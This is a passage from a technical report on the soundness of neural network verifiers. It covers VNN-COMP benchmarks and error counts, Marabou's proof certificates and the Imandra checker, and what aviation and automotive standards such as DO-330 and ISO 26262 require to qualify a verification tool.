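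Two libraries can also run the same ONNX file differently, because ONNX does not fix the order of additions. In 32-bit arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0 from left to right, but 1 if the computer subtracts first. A library may also choose between several convolution algorithms, or merge neighbouring layers to save time. A proof may hold for one way of running the network and fail for another.

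### Problems with known answers

Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester proposed the SAT ReLU benchmark to VNN-COMP to test verifiers for bugs. It encodes 100 logical formulas as networks, 50 known to be satisfiable and 50 known to be unsatisfiable, so every problem has a known correct verdict.

Each network input stands for a variable and can take any value from 0 (false) to 1 (true). Each clause of the formula has a hidden neuron that outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. For the clause "A or not B", the neuron computes ReLU(B − A), which is 1 only when A is 0 and B is 1. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so it equals 1 only when every clause is true. To rule out values between 0 and 1, the second output sums x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the inputs. Each term is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The formula is satisfiable exactly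 when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0.

Manino and colleagues chose the correct answers in advance for a related set of 96 networks. For a satisfiable formula, they choose the values of the variables first and then add random clauses that those values satisfy. For an unsatisfiable one, they start from the contradiction "A and not A" and repeatedly replace a clause c with two clauses, "c or B" and "c or not B". Together these are equivalent to c, so the formula grows but stays contradictory. They also found a mistake in an earlier published encoding, where the condition meant to force inputs to 0 or 1 is also true of every value in between.

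In 2026, α,β-CROWN, vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 problems correctly. CORA gave one incorrect answer and SuperSimple gave 14. Rounding may explain SuperSimple's errors. On a satisfiable formula, the first output can reach exactly 1. If rounding lowers the computed upper limit from 1 to 0.9999999, the verifier can wrongly conclude that the output never reaches 1. This explanation is consistent with SuperSimple finding no valid counterexample for 16 of the satisfiable formulas.

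NeuralSAT had a perfect score on the SAT ReLU benchmark but gave 94 incorrect answers on other problems. Every SAT ReLU network has a single hidden layer, so the benchmark cannot expose a fault in the code for convolutions.

The α,β-CROWN team proposed SoundnessBench, which uses convolutions. Many verifiers, including n2v and SuperSimple, begin with a gradient search for counterexamples, so the designers put counterexamples where this search is unlikely to find them. A sound verifier will either find them by branch and bound or give no answer, whereas a verifier with faulty bounds may claim to have proved a property that the designers know to be false.

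Five tools (α,β-CROWN, vibecheck, PyRAT, CORA and NeuralSAT) each proved 14 of the 60 properties in 2026. For the other properties, α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, vibecheck 39, NeuralSAT 13, PyRAT 7 and CORA none. PyRAT and CORA missed most of the counterexamples, but they gave no incorrect answers, which is what soundness requires. NeuralSAT gave eight incorrect answers, and α,β-CROWN gave one on its own team's benchmark.

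Other benchmarks are much less likely to expose incorrect proofs. The α,β-CROWN team also proposed one on vision transformers, and left out most problems for which a strong search had already found a counterexample. The team warns that the benchmark may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers. In 2026 ACT reported proofs for all 200 of the benchmark's problems, while α,β-CROWN proved 123, vibecheck 111 and PyRAT 70. ACT may have an unusually good method for transformers, but it was far weaker on other image networks, with 35 proofs on CIFAR-100 against 127 for α,β-CROWN, and it gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. No tool found a counterexample to any of the 200 properties, so ACT would have received the same 100 points, out of its total of 650, even if some of its proofs were wrong. The original SoundnessBench research also covered vision transformers, so running ACT on those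 networks would be a quick way to check whether it handles transformers correctly.

According to its developers, as reported by Ladner and colleagues, ACT checks its bounds by running the network on sample inputs and testing whether the resulting values lie within them. In the worked example, f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a run at x = 0.3 would show that an upper bound of 0.2 on the first neuron is wrong, because the neuron's value is 0.3. This check can catch a wrong bound even when the final verdict is right, but only if a sample input produces a value outside that bound.

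### What the 2026 count of incorrect results includes

VNN-COMP counts three mistakes as incorrect results and penalises them equally: a proof that another tool's counterexample refutes, a counterexample that does not work, and a missing counterexample.

Ladner and colleagues count 1,135 incorrect results in the 2026 regular track but do not separate false proofs from invalid counterexamples. The totals for each benchmark help identify the type of error in some cases. An incorrect result on a property that holds must be a false claim of a violation, while one on a property that fails could be either a false proof or an invalid counterexample. The last column applies this reasoning and assumes that the leading tools' proofs are correct.

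| Tool | Incorrect results | Where | What the totals show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks | Mostly invalid counterexamples, by its developer's account |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP (86), SoundnessBench (8) | At least 65 are on properties that fail |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP (54), malware detection (2), ACAS Xu (1), control systems (1) | The ACAS Xu error is on a property that fails; the rest are unclear |
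| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU | Unclear |
| ACT | 10 | Distribution shift (7), ACAS Xu (3) | 7 are on properties that fail, and at least 2 on properties that hold |
| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN | Both are on properties that fail |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU | The formula is satisfiable, so the property fails |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench | Unclear |

The totals alone do not show that any proof was false. At least two of ACT's errors were not false proofs, because other tools proved those properties. The organisers publish each tool's result file, so anyone could settle the remaining cases by checking which penalised answers were unsat.

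SobolBox's two errors were probably false proofs, because its developer says that its unsat answers are unsound. The program samples the network's outputs, searches for the extremes, and answers unsat if the range it finds contains no violation, so it could miss a narrow peak between samples. On the cGAN benchmark it also earned points for nine "proofs", one more than any other tool, although its method cannot prove that no violation exists.

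The count also omits false proofs that no other tool contradicted. The α,β-CROWN team kept some problems with counterexamples in the CIFAR-100 benchmark, about 18% of the total, to help expose unsound tools. Ladner and colleagues plan to explore scoring against known answers where they exist, so the 2026 scores for SAT ReLU presumably still depended on one tool contradicting another.

### Counterexamples that work on only one machine

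The VNN-COMP 2025 organisers ranked the tools twice because some counterexamples worked on one machine and failed on another. They discussed the problem while preparing the report, and Wu (2025) told participants about it in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, nearly four months after the results.

Allowing a tolerance would be one remedy, but it can change the problem. In the worked example, f(x) is at most 1 for every x in [−1, 1]. If the organisers accepted inputs up to 0.0001 outside the range, x = 1.00005 would count as a counterexample to this property. One tool could then prove the property while another refuted it, and the rules would treat both as correct.

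The 2026 rule requires inputs to respect their limits exactly and applies its tolerance of 0.0001 only to outputs. The organisers ignore any output values in the counterexample file and recalculate them with the fixed ONNX Runtime version, on the CPU of the machine type the team chose. Only an exact violation counts against another tool's proof.

The input x = 1.00005 now fails because it is out of range. The input x = 1 gives an output of exactly 1, and a violation needs more than 1, so the property holds. The input still earns full points because it falls within the tolerance. A tool that proves the property also earns full points. Contradictory answers can therefore still both score without penalty, but only on very close cases.

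Even an exact violation in the organisers' run may not occur on the device where someone eventually uses the network.

### Testing the program instead of the network

Another approach is to verify the code that runs the network. Software verifiers, such as those in SV-COMP, can reason about floating-point arithmetic as the processor performs it, so in principle they can find faults like the one in SoftSign. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 C programs ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Each program contains a property to check, which holds in 450 programs and fails in 462.

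The researchers established the right answers in several ways. For a function with one input, they tried every 32-bit number, about four billion. They built some networks so that the answer followed from the design, and for others they relied on known counterexamples. Mathematical facts do not always hold in the programs. Of the benchmark's 115 properties of mathematical and activation functions, such as never decreasing, 29 fail in 32-bit arithmetic.

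On average, the verifiers gave correct verdicts on 11% of the programs, incorrect verdicts on 3%, and no verdict on the rest, so about one in five of their verdicts was wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Part of the difficulty is that C programs call library functions such as exp, whose exact results depend on the library. The researchers also supplied explicit code for these functions, but this made little difference.

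These results show that a user who needs a proof about the actual code of a large network can't yet get one by switching to a software verifier. They don't measure the VNN-COMP tools, which handle much larger networks but mostly reason about real numbers. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for rounding on a CPU, but it solves only part of the problem because it analyses a network file and not the finished program.

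The benchmark has also helped improve the tools. Manino and colleagues report that most of the verifiers improved dramatically between 2023 and 2024, after the release of the first version. Version 2.0, which has been part of SV-COMP since the 2026 edition, has had a more moderate effect so far. They also ran versions of one verifier, ESBMC, going back to 2018 and found that its performance did not improve steadily. An update to a maintained tool can therefore make it worse at a particular task, and only a fixed set of problems with known answers reliably reveals that.

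### Proof certificates

Like ny, Marabou can write certificates, which let users check a proof without trusting the verifier. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues) describes what Marabou's certificates contain and how a small separate program, the proof checker, confirms each step.

Marabou turns the network and the property into linear equations, lower and upper limits for each variable, and a list of ReLU neurons. Take the worked example again, with the property that f(x) is at most 1.5 on [−1, 1]. Let p and q be the outputs of the two neurons and y their sum. Two further variables, a and b, measure how far each neuron's output exceeds its input. The equations are:

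p + q − y = 0
p − x − a = 0
q + x − b = 0

The variables p, q, a and b all lie between 0 and 1, and a counterexample would need y to be at least 1.5. The certificate records one split, on whether the first neuron is off (p = 0) or on (a = 0), and a list of multipliers for each case.

If the neuron is off, the multipliers are 1, 0 and 0, which select the first equation. With p = 0, its left side is at most 0 + 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, but it must equal 0, so no counterexample exists in this case.

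If the neuron is on, the multipliers are 1, −1 and −1. Adding the three equations with these weights cancels p, q and x, and leaves a + b − y = 0. With a = 0, the left side is again at most −0.5, another contradiction. The two cases cover every input, so the property holds.

By the Farkas lemma, such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear equations and limits has no solution. To check a certificate, a program confirms that each split matches a ReLU neuron in the problem, updates the limits for the two cases, and adds up the equations at the end of each branch. It doesn't have to choose splits or solve linear programs, which account for most of a verifier's complexity. Rounding errors in the multipliers are usually harmless, because any multipliers that produce a contradiction prove the case, however the verifier found them. If rounding removes the contradiction, the checker rejects the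 certificate.

Marabou's own certificate checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, so it could itself make rounding errors. Desmartin and colleagues wrote a second checker in Imandra, a programming language that is also a theorem prover. Their checker uses exact arithmetic, and they proved in Imandra that if it accepts a certificate, the problem has no counterexample.

Both checkers were tested on two sets of problems. One set was about vehicle collisions and used a network of 137 ReLU neurons, and the other was about robot navigation and used a network of 32 ReLU neurons. The table gives average times in seconds.

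| Step | Vehicle collisions | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou finds the proof | 5.40 | 5.62 |
| Marabou's own checker | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| Imandra checker | 24.64 | 26.72 |

Both checkers accepted all 456 proofs in the test. The Imandra checker took nearly five times as long to check the proofs as Marabou took to find them. Desmartin and colleagues attribute this partly to exact arithmetic and partly to simple data structures that they could replace with faster ones.

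The test left out 50 of Marabou's 506 proofs because their files were 5 MB or larger. File size could become a serious obstacle on bigger networks, because each branch of a proof needs its own multiplier for each equation, and each ReLU neuron adds two equations. A proof with a million branches for a network with 10,000 ReLU neurons would take about 160 GB if the file stored every multiplier in eight bytes. Leaving out the zeros would reduce this, but competition networks are often far larger than those in the test.

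Few verifiers besides Marabou and ny produce certificates. Cordeiro and colleagues compared eight tools, including α,β-CROWN, and found that only Marabou and CBMC, a verifier for C programs, produced them. NeuralSAT's developers have since published a paper on generating and checking proofs. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs for unsat answers as a longer-term goal for VNN-COMP. Marabou, which has the best-documented certificates, no longer competes in VNN-COMP.

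A certificate can stay useful after the verifier that produced it has stopped working. Someone who wants to confirm a result ten years later needs the certificate, the original problem and a checker, but no GPU, Gurobi licence or old version of PyTorch. The Imandra checker depends on a company's software, but its core algorithm takes about fifteen lines of code, so writing a replacement would be much easier than repairing a verifier. An independent check also lets regulated industries rely less on the verifier itself.

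The guarantee covers only the equations in the file. If Marabou misread the ONNX file, the certificate would be a correct proof about the wrong network. The equations also describe exact arithmetic, so rounding may still cause the program that runs the network to violate the property. The Imandra checker handles only ReLU neurons, so it can't check networks that use other functions, such as transformers. If the developers retrain their network, the old certificate no longer applies, and they need a working verifier to produce a new one.

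## What safety assurance asks of a verifier

A company that wants to put a neural network on an aircraft or in a car has to persuade an assessor that it is safe. It usually does this with an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. A verifier's verdict can be part of the evidence, but the assessor will also want reasons to trust the verifier.

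### How a verdict enters the argument

Suppose a network estimates how many hours of life a bearing has left, and the company claims that sensor noise cannot raise the estimate by more than ten hours. A verifier returns unsat on 500 test cases. The claim follows only if four things are true:

- The input ranges in the VNN-LIB files cover the noise that the real sensor produces.
- The 500 cases represent the conditions that the bearing will meet.
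- The ONNX file behaves like the program installed in the equipment.
- The unsat verdicts are correct.

Tool qualification covers only whether the verdicts are correct, so engineers have to argue for everything else separately. Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the distance between the objects a system deals with and the numbers its network receives. A proof about inputs within 0.01 of a recorded value is of little use until someone works out what 0.01 means in units of vibration. They also mention a working group preparing a version of ONNX for safety-related systems, though they described it as embryonic in January 2025.

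Guidance from the University of York on assuring machine learning allows either tests or formal methods, but the results must give users enough information to judge whether the model suits their application. Along with an "unsat" result, users therefore need the exact network, property, verifier version and settings.

### Tool qualification in aviation

DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, requires more evidence the more harm a failure could do, with levels from D (minor effects) to A (catastrophic ones). Much of that evidence comes from tests. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, explains why the usual ways of judging tests fail for neural networks. One measure is structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests exercise, and a network reaches 100% too easily. In his example, f(x) = ReLU(x)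 + ReLU(−x), the inputs 0.5 and −0.5 switch each neuron on once and off once, which gives full neuron coverage but reveals nothing about the output at x = 1. DO-178C also expects engineers to trace code back to requirements, but no single weight in a network corresponds to a requirement.

A proof over a whole range of inputs would fill part of this gap. The company would then have to show that it can trust the verifier as it had trusted the tests. Rapita Systems, a vendor of testing tools, explains that a tool needs qualification when a company uses it to meet a DO-178C objective without verifying the tool's output. The rules for qualification are in a companion standard, DO-330. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency lists both standards, along with DO-333, a supplement on formal methods, in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*.

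DO-330 has five tool qualification levels (TQLs), of which TQL-1 is the most demanding. The level depends on the software and on how a faulty tool could affect it.

| What the tool could do | Software level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error, because its output becomes part of the airborne software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when its output also justifies dropping other checks or development steps | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
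| Miss an error, with no other step dropped | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A verifier doesn't write airborne code, so the worst it can do is miss an error by reporting a false proof. If the company used that proof in place of tests, the verifier would need TQL-4 for software at levels A and B, and TQL-5 at levels C and D. If the company ran the tests anyway, TQL-5 would be enough at every level. AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215* notes that the previous edition of the standard treated all verification tools alike, while the current one separates them by how much credit the company claims.

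TQL-5 and TQL-4 differ most in who has to supply the evidence. At TQL-5 the company can do nearly all the work itself. It writes down what the tool must do in its project, tests the tool against that list on the machines it will use, examines the known faults, and controls exactly which version it uses. TQL-4 also calls for requirements for the tool itself, tests that cover them, and records of how the developers managed the work. A university group seldom keeps such records, and a company can't easily reconstruct them after the student who wrote the code has left.

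DO-333 also requires the applicant to justify the soundness of the method. The proofs in a verifier's research papers partly do this, but most assume exact real arithmetic, so an assessor could reasonably ask whether they still hold under rounding.

Few formal tools had been qualified, even for conventional software, when NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* began in 2014. Over two years, Kestrel Technology, Honeywell and SIFT simulated the qualification of two tools, Java PathFinder and CodeHawk, and published the paperwork for others to reuse. They also studied soundness problems in three categories of formal tool. Anyone qualifying a neural network verifier could use these documents as a template, but would have to write the part about networks from scratch.

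### Tool confidence in road vehicles

Part 8 of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers tools. A company first determines whether a fault in a tool could introduce an error into a safety-related product or leave one undetected. If not, the tool has impact TI1 and needs no qualification. Otherwise it has impact TI2, and the company has to estimate how likely the rest of its process is to catch the tool's mistake.

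| Chance that the rest of the process catches the mistake | Tool confidence level for a TI2 tool | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| High (TD1) | TCL1 | None |
| Medium (TD2) | TCL2 | Required |
| Low or unknown (TD3) | TCL3 | Required, with the strictest choice of methods |

A verifier whose proofs replaced testing would be classed as TI2. It would probably also be classed as TD3, because false proofs are hard to detect, and would then need qualification at TCL3.

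ISO 26262 lists four ways to qualify a tool: a record of successful use, an assessment of how its developers work, validation of the tool, and development of the tool under a safety standard. For TCL3 tools in the two most critical classes of vehicle function (ASIL C and D), it highly recommends validation or development under a safety standard. For the less critical classes, it recommends the other two methods more strongly.

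A record of use counts as evidence only for the version of a verifier that built up the record. Six years of competition results don't belong to a single version, because teams change their code every year. Validation is more realistic for a research tool, but it includes examining how the tool responds to abnormal conditions. A validation team would have to explain results like the unexplained errors that Spek got from α,β-CROWN with random settings.

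According to slides from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-related products (*Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views*, 2026), two newer documents deal with AI more directly. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles, and a draft of ISO 22440 has an appendix on classifying AI tools. That appendix may help little with verifiers, because most of them contain no AI.

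ISO/IEC 24029-2, from 2023, is the standard closest to what verifiers do. It describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of a neural network, and covers four kinds of property: whether the output stays stable over a set of inputs, how sensitive it is to changes, which inputs matter to it, and which outputs the network can reach. A company can use the standard to state precisely what it has proved and over which inputs. But following the standard would not qualify the verifier, because it covers the analysis and not the program that performs it.

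### ForMuLA

The most direct attempt to fit network verification into certification is ForMuLA (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance), a joint project of EASA and Collins Aerospace that reported in April 2023. Its test case was a deep network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, maintenance staff on the ground use the estimate, so an error is less dangerous than a wrong steering command.

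Collins had already offered networks of this kind to VNN-COMP. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) gives its motive as providing researchers with a realistic aerospace case, and the 2026 competition still used the benchmark. As Kaulen and colleagues describe it, the benchmark has three kinds of property:

- Robustness, meaning that small changes around a recorded input must not change the estimate much.
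- Monotonicity, tested with steady shifts of 5% to 20% away from a recorded input.
- "If-then" properties, which require the estimate to fall in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges.

Cofer calls the behaviour around recorded points *stability* and reserves *robustness* for inputs near the edge of the conditions the system is designed for. What verification researchers call local robustness is therefore stability to an aviation assessor, and proofs of it do not show robustness in Cofer's sense.

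*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Collins team approached such a network. The requirements apply to every input the estimator might receive, which is too much for current verifiers. The team therefore replaced each requirement with many local properties, defined around the points of the test dataset, and gave these to an existing verifier. They combined abstract interpretation, which bounds the output and can prove a property, with simulation, which searches for a violation. If neither technique settles a case, the company needs other evidence for it.

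Kirov and colleagues report that their numerical results confirm the approach is applicable. The weak point for an assurance case is replacing the whole input range with test points, because proofs around those points don't cover the space between them. They left deriving limits on the resulting error to future work.

EASA concluded that formal methods can provide evidence for several of its certification objectives, including stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour. It also concluded that the tools need further development in scalability and applicability before they are ready for machine-learning applications. The project recommended no specific verifier. Cofer's slides, from a month after the report, list α,β-CROWN, NNV, Marabou, VeriNet and the best tools in VNN-COMP as candidates, although VeriNet had already made its last appearance in that competition.

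Cofer proposes two starting points. For software at level D, he would test the network as a black box, which hardly requires a verifier. For software up to level A, he would accept only simple networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs, where formal methods could help rule out unintended behaviour. Verifiers perform best on such networks, as their results on ACAS Xu show. But at levels A and B, a verifier whose proofs replace testing must be qualified at TQL-4.

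### What followed

EASA had already launched a larger project, MLEAP, with Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and Numalis, a company that sells formal analysis of AI systems. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) studied three applications: transcribing air traffic control speech, spotting damage on aircraft, and ACAS Xu. One task covered robustness and stability and used ForMuLA as an input. Another was to find ways to tell whether a dataset is complete and representative. None of the methods tried measured this directly, and all needed expert interpretation. This matters for the 500 bearing cases, because a verifier can't compensate for a badly chosen set of points.

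EASA has since moved from research towards rules, opening a consultation on 10 November 2025 on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act and is meant to apply across aviation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the proposal's requirements as technology-neutral, so applicants will presumably have to choose their own verifiers and justify the choice. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal, applying the framework to individual aviation domains, would follow in 2026.

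On 3 June 2026 EASA also published Proposed Issue 3 of its Concept Paper, the guidance that its rulemaking builds on, and gave the public ten weeks to comment. The new issue extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI, and systems with more autonomy than the earlier issues covered.

Two standards bodies, SAE and EUROCAE, are also writing an industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324, due at the end of 2026 according to ELISA's slides. In Cofer's 2023 outline of the draft, engineers must show after training that the network generalises and that it is stable and robust. They then build the program that will fly, verify it by traditional methods, and show that it preserves the trained network's properties. A proof about the ONNX file helps with the first task, but engineers must still do the rest.

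A 2024 NASA report includes formal methods among the evidence for certifying machine-learning components, but leaves open what counts as sufficient evidence at each level of criticality.

### Marabou against the demands

Marabou is a good verifier to measure against these demands because aerospace engineers have already used it. Cong Liu, Cofer and Denis Osipychev applied it to a Boeing collision-avoidance network. They found that the aircraft always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but did not turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance. Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025), at Thales and the KTH Royal Institute of Technology, used it to check local robustness in networks that detect faults on satellites. A verifier needs qualification if engineers rely on its proofs, but not if they only use it to find faults in a network.

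| Demand | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed version | Met | Version 2.0 has its own paper, and Isac's 2026 tutorial installs the tool with pip |
| Documented requirements | Partly met | Wu and colleagues describe what the tool supports, but a research paper is not a list of requirements to test one by one |
| Known-error list | Partly met | Ecosyste.ms counted 72 public issues in the year to September 2024, with faults and requests mixed together |
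| Regression tests | Partly met | Vehicle's developers reported automatic tests after each change, but Brix and colleagues describe wrong proofs in the 2024 competition |
| Support over the product's service life | Unmet | University groups maintain it, and Wu, the lead author in 2024, has since changed employer |
| Licence continuity | Met without Gurobi | Its developers told the 2024 competition that it needs no licence |
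| Reruns after an operating-system change | Unmet | The automatic tests that Vehicle describes check changes to Marabou, not changes to a customer's computers |

A company could pay to fix several of these gaps itself. It could write the requirements, identify which issues might cause a false proof, and repeat its tests whenever it changed the operating system. DO-330 already expects a tool's user to assess such a change. Support is harder to buy, because it may be needed for the thirty years an aircraft can stay in service, and Marabou's first paper is only seven years old. The company could hire someone to maintain its own copy of the open-source code, but that person would have to learn the code without help from the people who wrote it.

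α,β-CROWN would do worse on some rows. Its 2026 results come from the competition copy that Ladner and colleagues list, so a company that cited them would have to qualify a version that the developers advise against using. Gurobi's licence and supported versions could also become part of the case.

### Who sells long-term support

For conventional software, companies sell the missing paperwork. MathWorks' *DO Qualification Kit (for DO-178 and DO-254)* contains plans, operational requirements, test cases and procedures for specific versions of the company's Simulink and Polyspace verification tools. MathWorks' *Tool Qualification* explains that customers pay for the kit separately and can use it on any number of projects. Where relevant, the kit includes references on the soundness of the formal techniques. The German company AbsInt sells analysers for ordinary code, and its *Relation to safety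 standards* describes a safety manual and support kits that match these tools to DO-330's requirements.

These kits cost money because somebody has to update them for each version. They also cover few products for neural networks. MathWorks helps its customers run α,β-CROWN from MATLAB, but α,β-CROWN is in neither of the product families the kit names, so a customer who bought the kit would still have to qualify the verifier themselves.

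CEA-List falls between a university and a vendor. Companies have to negotiate a licence for PyRAT, so the length and content of any support depend on the contract. A customer would want that contract to include access to the source code, which is closed.

Safe Intelligence, a sponsor of the 2026 competition, may show one way for academic knowledge to survive in a commercial product. Its founder, Alessio Lomuscio, leads the Imperial College group that wrote VeriNet and Venus. The company agrees terms with each customer, and a small company can also close or change direction. Numalis, which had 23 employees according to its slides for the MLEAP Consortium, offers its analysis as an online service. Customers avoid installation problems, but the vendor controls when the version changes, so a customer with a qualified version would need a promise that that version will stay available.

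### Checking the answer instead of the tool

Some of this effort may be unnecessary. DO-178C requires a tool to be qualified only if nobody verifies its output, so a company could verify the output instead. Similarly, under ISO 26262, a tool whose mistakes are very likely to be caught is rated TCL1 and needs no qualification. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) said that an AI-based tool may not need qualification if someone independently verifies its outputs.

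Proof certificates make this practical for Marabou. The company would qualify only the separate checker and could then update the verifier or the operating system under it without repeating the qualification. Most of the unmet and partly met demands in the table would no longer matter, including support over the service life, since any future verifier that wrote the same kind of certificate could replace Marabou.

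This argument is strong for small ReLU networks, and Cofer expects certification to begin with simple networks. It is weaker for other networks because the published tests of the Imandra checker covered only small ones. The company would also have to qualify the step that turns the ONNX file into equations, or check it by hand, because a certificate doesn't cover that step.

A second verifier is easier to arrange, but its value depends on how independent the two tools are. Suppose each one wrongly proves one in a thousand false properties. If their errors are unrelated, they will both wrongly prove about one in a million. If half of each tool's errors come from a shared component, they will both wrongly prove about one in 2,000. Many verifiers do share components or methods, as SuperSimple does with α,β-CROWN and n2v with NNV, and most ignore rounding errors.

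A second verifier can confirm a result only if it can prove that result itself. If n2v had checked NNV's 2026 proofs on ACAS Xu, it would have left at least 50 of them unconfirmed.

Cofer's slides describe supervising the network while it runs, so that less depends on proofs. In a collision-avoidance demonstration, one planner was a neural network and the other a conventional backup. A monitor predicted the paths of both aircraft, assessed the two plans and switched to the backup when necessary. The team tested it with a deliberately defective network. The company can develop and certify such a monitor as ordinary software, but the monitor needs a simple rule for recognising a dangerous answer and a safe alternative to switch to. A system that uses a camera to find the runway may have neither.
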